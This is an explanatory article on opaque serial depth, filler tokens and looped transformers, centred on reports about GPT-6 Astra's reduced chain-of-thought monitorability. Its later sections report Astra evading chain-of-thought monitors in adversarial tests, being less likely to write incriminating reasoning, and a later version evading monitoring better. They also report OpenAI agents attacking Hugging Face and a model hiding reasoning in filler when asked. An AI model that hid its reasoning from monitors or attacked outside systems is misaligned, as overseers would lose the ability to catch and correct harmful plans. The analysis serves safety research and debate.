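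For the models that do benefit, Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem multiplies the no-CoT horizon by about 1.3. By the estimate from *Think Fast*, a 100-layer model would get the same improvement from about 11 more layers. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that extra positions are a poor substitute for written steps. Counting to 300 takes at least 300 tokens, and the model does as much arithmetic on each of them as it would on a token of reasoning. (It does save time, because the filler is already in the prompt and the model can process it in parallel.)

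### Why filler adds no depth

When a model works something out at one dot, later dots can use it only in layers above the one that produced it, as with any stored result. Writing the result down would feed it back in at layer 1, but here the next token is always a dot, regardless of what the model has found. A thousand dots therefore give a 100-layer model a thousand more places to compute, but still at most 100 layer-steps in sequence.

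In circuit terms, filler tokens add gates but not depth. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC0, while one that writes out enough steps can solve problems outside it. Filler should therefore help when the model can work on many parts of a problem in parallel, or when the model has enough layers but too few token positions.

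In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when they solve small systems of equations. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the models had to find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on such problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

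Each value depends on the one before, but such a short chain needs only a small part of a large model's depth, so the number of layers was probably not the limit. The gain also depends heavily on the task. Greenblatt found no significant benefit from filler when DeepSeek V3 did ordinary arithmetic.

Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer and position into tokens, to see where each value appeared:

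- **No filler:** the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer near the top.
- **25 dots:** the values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread across the dots.
- **Written reasoning:** each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

With filler, the model therefore seems to run an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, as the theory predicts, rather than a hidden chain of thought in which it finishes one step and starts the next from the bottom layer.

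To check whether the model used what it had computed at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the KV cache entries for the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases. In 6.4%, the model gave exactly the answer the transplanted value implied. The dots therefore contributed to the answer, although the model could often reach it in other ways.

The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing the right answers. For each problem, a program listed the 50 most likely tokens from the hidden states, and a second language model picked out the values that seemed to matter. The best second model found 82 to 94% of the intermediate values. People can therefore sometimes read unwritten reasoning, at least on tasks that break cleanly into a few numbers or names. The method may not work on a long plan, which has no such short list of intermediate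 values.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a simple measure of how far a model can reason between tokens, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth to avoid this. The calculation has three parts:

1. Describe everything the model does as a circuit in which each gate takes at most two numbers.
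2. Mark the points where the information is readable, such as written tokens.
3. Find the longest path between readable points, using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

Gates can add numbers in pairs, as with the cup shuffles, so summing n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels (log₂ n, rounded up). Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually too hard, so researchers calculate an upper limit on its depth from a circuit they can construct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits this way of 4,490 levels for Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's small open models, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

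Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, changed the rules for gates and gave a stricter definition of readable text. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is approximately

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state and S is the length of the text in tokens.

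Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has four sums whose length grows with the size of the hidden state, two in attention and two in the feed-forward part, and these give the first term. Attention also adds up information from all S positions. Of the 17 levels, 7 come from assuming attention heads of 128 numbers, 2 from assuming a feed-forward part four times as wide as the hidden state, and 8 from smaller operations.

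For a model with 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S is 17, so the depth is

100 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 100 × 86 = 8,600

| How the 100-layer model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 8,600 |
| Uses 1,000 filler tokens | 8,600 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary text | 8,600 |
| Loops its whole stack twice | 17,200 |
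| Uses 1,000 continuous thoughts | 8.6 million |
| Samples 1,000 abstract tokens | 8.6 million |

The abstract tokens come last because people could never read them, even though the model samples them like words. Doubling the length of the text hardly matters by comparison, since it adds only one level per layer, or 100 in total.

The absolute numbers depend on the rules for gates. In a worked example, Redwood Research puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, measured in the same way. (OpenAI's Pachocki has given a relative figure for Astra, comparing it with GPT-4.)

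Depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. In such models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split it between model size and training text in the usual way, Redwood Research calculates that depth would grow by

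5^(1/8) = 1.22 times a year

At that rate, ordinary growth would take more than three years to add as much depth as a second loop would. Based on an uncertain estimate from *Think Fast*, growth in depth alone would double the no-CoT horizon about every 16 months. For models that can write, recent estimates suggest the horizon doubles about every four months.

### What the measure misses

Opaque serial depth limits what a model could compute in sequence, but it doesn't measure how much of that depth the model uses. Coconut can pass results from one thought to the next, yet its answers on ProsQA hardly change without the thoughts. The measure also doesn't count parallel work. For example, DeepSeek V3's score on the equations nearly doubled with filler that added almost nothing to its depth.

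Measured depth can also overstate how much a model can work out without writing. DeepSeek V4-Pro runs a series of rescalings on groups of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 levels, for a total of about 12,200, which is most of the model's measured depth. The operation uses no learned parameters, and Redwood Research considers it incapable of any dangerous hidden reasoning. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

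If many agents with deep recurrence work together and send each other hidden states instead of text, the longest path may be no longer than before, but far more computation happens without readable text. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total FLOPs that a group of models can perform without communicating in readable text.

### When the text itself is hard to read

Ordinary tokens count as readable in depth calculations, even if training has made the chain of thought hard to follow. Training can have this effect without any change to the architecture. For example, reinforcement learning led DeepSeek's R1-Zero to mix English and Chinese.

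Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore such changes so that companies can calculate depth before training starts. Redwood Research considered counting only text that stays legible but weakly opposes the idea. That rule would encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, and the model might then learn to write reasoning that reads well but differs from the reasoning it used.

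Researchers can test whether the meaning of a chain of thought matters by having a second model reword it partway through, keeping what a person would understand from it, and having the first model continue from the new version. If performance falls sharply, the original wording may have carried information that people can't see. A smaller fall can have harmless causes. Redwood Research cites work by von Recum and colleagues (2026) in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that current models can cope with some kinds of rewording if they are trained for it.

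A transcript can also be readable without revealing the model's reasoning. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in text, some examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. The researchers asked the model to do this, so the result doesn't show that models hide their reasoning this way unprompted.

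## What is known about recurrence in GPT-6 Astra, and what does it cost in legibility?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably runs some of its layers more than once per token. OpenAI has not published the architecture and has said only that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's tests show that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has established that repeating layers is the cause.

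### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Recurrent depth means looping computation at a single token, as in Huginn, rather than passing a hidden state from one token to the next.

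Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused, but Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to the post.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) comes closest to confirming that Astra uses recurrence. It reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that OpenAI does use it. But this is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki's own statement, which Raschka reproduces, doesn't mention looping. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops its layers, but he points out that OpenAI could have reached the same depth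 with twice as many ordinary layers.

Outsiders have also guessed at the number of loops. The blog Astral Codex Ten supposes that there are two to four.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | Unnamed source in *The Information* | Reported, and OpenAI hasn't denied it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, paraphrased by Kahn | Reported |
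| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Confirmed by OpenAI, but outsiders can't check it |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Astra loops two to four times | Astral Codex Ten | Guess |

### What "a factor of two" allows

OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 as an illustration. If that were right, Astra could apply up to 240 layers to each token, and very different designs would fit:

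| Possible design | Layers stored | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|
| All layers run once | 240 | 240 |
| All layers run twice | 120 | 240 |
| All layers run four times | 60 | 240 |
| 20 layers run once, 44 run five times | 64 | 240 |

Pachocki's figure therefore doesn't tell us how many loops Astra uses, or whether it uses any.

It is also unclear what he counted. If the computation graph includes every path that avoids written text, his limit rules out both recurrence across tokens and loops that share a KV cache, because their depth grows with the length of the text. If he counted only the layers that one token passes through, Astra could still have either feature. The broader reading is more natural, but a short post on X may not be precise.

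The figure also applies to the models as OpenAI runs them now. It doesn't show the largest number of loops OpenAI tried in training, or whether the company could raise the number later without training a new model.

If only written text carries information from one token to the next, Astra still depends heavily on text. With 240 layers and four heavy operations per layer, it performs 960 heavy operations before it has to write something. This is well below the limit of 100,000 in Fabien Roger's test for whether a system primarily uses text.

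### Is Astra more efficient?

Kahn writes that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies, and the figure is much higher than tests at equal compute suggest. Raschka describes a more careful estimate from SMELT, a September 2026 study of looped mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion parameters. SMELT ran the middle half of the layers twice, then made the model narrower and added experts so that it roughly matched an ordinary model in compute per token, total parameters and cache size. It estimates from fitted curves that looping cuts the training compute needed for the same prediction error by 6.8% to 18%. The saving is modest, but it supports the idea that loops suit mixtures of experts better than other transformers.

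The public evidence on Astra concerns time and text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. These times come from a simulation of the delays. On Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Astra finished tasks 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI had also updated Codex, the software that connects the model to the computer, so only part of that speedup comes from the model.

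Raschka finds that Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, although it doesn't write less at every effort setting. Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean fewer FLOPs. Suppose that Astra needs half as many tokens as Sol to reach the same result:

| Hypothetical change from Sol to Astra | Arithmetic per token | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Better training, same size, no loops | 1 | 0.5 |
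| Same layers, all run twice | 2 | 1 |
| Twice the active parameters, no loops | 2 | 1 |
| Twice the active parameters, all layers run twice | 4 | 2 |

The number of tokens is the same in every row, but the total arithmetic varies fourfold. Because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, outsiders can't tell which row is closest. Prices don't help much, as the comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna showed.

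Using fewer tokens isn't good evidence of looping, either. Raschka points out that Luna, a smaller model than Sol, writes 80% more tokens for similar results. A larger or better-trained model may get more steps right the first time, and so have less to correct in writing. Raschka attributes Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data. OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Macs for its models to practise using a computer, which might explain much of the improvement on OSWorld. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model on the same data with the same FLOPs, one with loops and one without.

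Tests without written reasoning come closer to measuring what depth adds. GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT time horizon of 3 minutes on *Think Fast*'s tasks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate from the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours.

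Doubling the number of layers would raise a 3-minute horizon to about 19 minutes, according to the uncertain formula in *Think Fast*. That falls within the estimated range, but it is weak evidence for looping because nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with GPT-5.5's, and repeated layers usually help less than new ones. The score improvements also suggest that more than depth changed. Astra's score rose from 63% to 100% on following chains of lookups, a task that extra depth should help with. But it also rose from 64% to 89% on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require a lot of knowledge, and loops seem to add little capacity for storing facts.

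### What readable reasoning is worth

A readable chain of thought can let an overseer notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but acknowledges that monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Its contributors include Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The chain of thought is informative partly because models need it to compute more steps in sequence than their fixed depth allows, so a monitor sees steps that the answer depends on. Incentives also matter, so OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. Pachocki describes monitoring the chain of thought as OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave in situations they weren't trained on. He accepts that monitoring won't reveal a harmful tendency that the model can act on without reasoning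 in text.

Looping reduces the need to write out reasoning, because a deeper model can do more computation before it produces a token. It doesn't directly affect the incentives to write reasoning out, which depend on what developers reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what is known about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Readable reasoning can therefore help investigators reconstruct an attack. The incident is weaker evidence that monitors would have stopped the attack in time, although Hashim reports that many people think better monitoring could have.

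OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues had already concluded in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought was effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that changes in training, data or scale could make it less effective. They proposed tests to track this. The main alternative is interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal states directly. According to Understanding AI, interpretability has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models.

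### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in Astra's system card, the document that describes its safety tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the more specific finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

Raschka associates the decline mostly with shorter and less informative reasoning, and compares Astra to a well-prepared student who needs less scratch paper in a mathematics exam. Length can't be the whole explanation, because much of the gap remains between outputs of the same length. Astra's reasoning must also reveal less per token. This could be because Astra does more computation between tokens without writing it down, or because it has learned to write differently.

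According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra avoided detection in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. The adversarial tests do not measure how often Astra would avoid detection without being told to.

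OpenAI also found that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system reads the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. A count of harmful actions would be easier to interpret.

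OpenAI responded by announcing additional chain-of-thought monitoring for Astra on the day *The Information* published its report, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out. The company now checks all external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant compute. If less legible reasoning made more checking necessary, the extra compute would have to be subtracted from any that looping saved. OpenAI has also concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

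### Did the loops cause the decline?

Pachocki's post on X says that monitorability is getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A few days later, Pachocki gave three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
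- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in text.

None of these is looping, but the last describes an effect that looping would probably have too. A model can get better at answering without written reasoning because it learned more in pretraining, because it applies more layers, or both. Read strictly, Pachocki's claim is that monitorability would be declining even without changes to the architecture, and loops could still make the decline steeper.

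The independent evidence doesn't separate the two causes either. Understanding AI cites a test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At that ratio, Astra would solve about 90% of the tasks if Fable solved half, and about 49% if Fable solved 10%. But the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than their depth.

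OpenAI was still investigating the root cause of the drop in Astra-class models. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there until about the start of October, had worked on finding it, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A direct test would compare Astra with an unlooped model that has similar training and performs equally well without CoT. If the unlooped model were just as hard to monitor, the cause would be greater ability without text, however a developer achieves it. If it were easier to monitor, looping itself would be making Astra harder to monitor.

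### Are repeated layers worse than extra layers?

A monitor gets one written token for every 64 layer-steps, whether the model runs 32 layers twice or 64 layers once. Astral Codex Ten points out that a developer could always have built the deeper model instead. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and few people objected to the increase. Anthropic could have trained an ordinary model as deep as Astra without anyone outside the company noticing.

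Raschka also doubts that looped transformers obscure reasoning much, and sees no strong evidence that they produce misleading chains of thought more often than ordinary transformers. Looped models might even be slightly easier to study. If developers train a model to give an answer after any number of loops, researchers can convert its state after each loop into a likely next token. But a few candidate tokens reveal far less than a paragraph of written reasoning, and the model doesn't depend on them the way it depends on text it has to read back.

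Many critics worry more about what comes next than about Astra itself. Kahn reports that before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The red line is an informal norm, since no company has a binding duty to avoid latent reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. According to Hashim, Pachocki's answer did not fully reassure Greenblatt. Some critics oppose giving up any monitorability for performance, because a small exception makes a larger one easier to justify.

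Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, shares the concern about a race toward more recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. They have some reason to worry about loops in particular. A company usually has to train a new and slower model to make an ordinary transformer deeper. With a looped model, it may be able to raise the loop count after training, as Huginn's developers did, and competition could tempt it to do so.

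But a company would gain from more loops only if they improved the results enough to justify the extra computation. Huginn's scores on most tests hardly changed after 16 loops, and Nanbeige's developers decided that a third loop wasn't worth it, according to Raschka. Astral Codex Ten adds that every loop uses compute that the model could have used to write more tokens, so at some point writing more tokens becomes the better use.

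The comparison with ordinary layers is a good argument against the claim that looping makes Astra uniquely unreadable. It doesn't address the worry about precedent, which depends on whether many more loops would be worthwhile in a model of Astra's size. Published experiments suggest they wouldn't be, but those experiments used much smaller models.

### Proposals to disclose depth

Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with precise technical specifications. Such a standard could include Sheffield and colleagues' proposal that companies report opaque serial depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's. Pachocki's statement is close to this format, but the depth of its reference model is secret. Outsiders would have learned much more from a comparison with GPT-3, whose 96 layers are public.

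To interpret a multiple, outsiders would also need to know whether it covers every unwritten path or only the layers applied to one token. They would need the largest number of loops used in training too, since the number in use today may be only an adjustable setting. A company could disclose all of this without revealing its data or training methods, though it might still regard the loop count as a trade secret.

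Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, publicly endorsed an industry proposal to avoid neuralese. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes a post crediting Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang with a central role in work toward a cross-company standard. OpenAI fired all three around the start of October 2026. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. Korbak believes he was fired for warning about monitorability.

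In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI and other leading companies not to pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while safety depends on it. They also denied being the source for *The Information*, but their denial does not show whether its report was accurate. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as writing that OpenAI's leaders claim to strongly agree with the letter.

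The researchers' request is broader than a limit on depth. According to OpenAI, Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023, so it would meet any limit that allowed depth to double, yet its monitorability fell substantially. A standard would therefore also need direct tests of how much a monitor can learn from the text, such as those Guan and colleagues proposed. Monitorability has continued to fall since Astra's release. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than the original at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.
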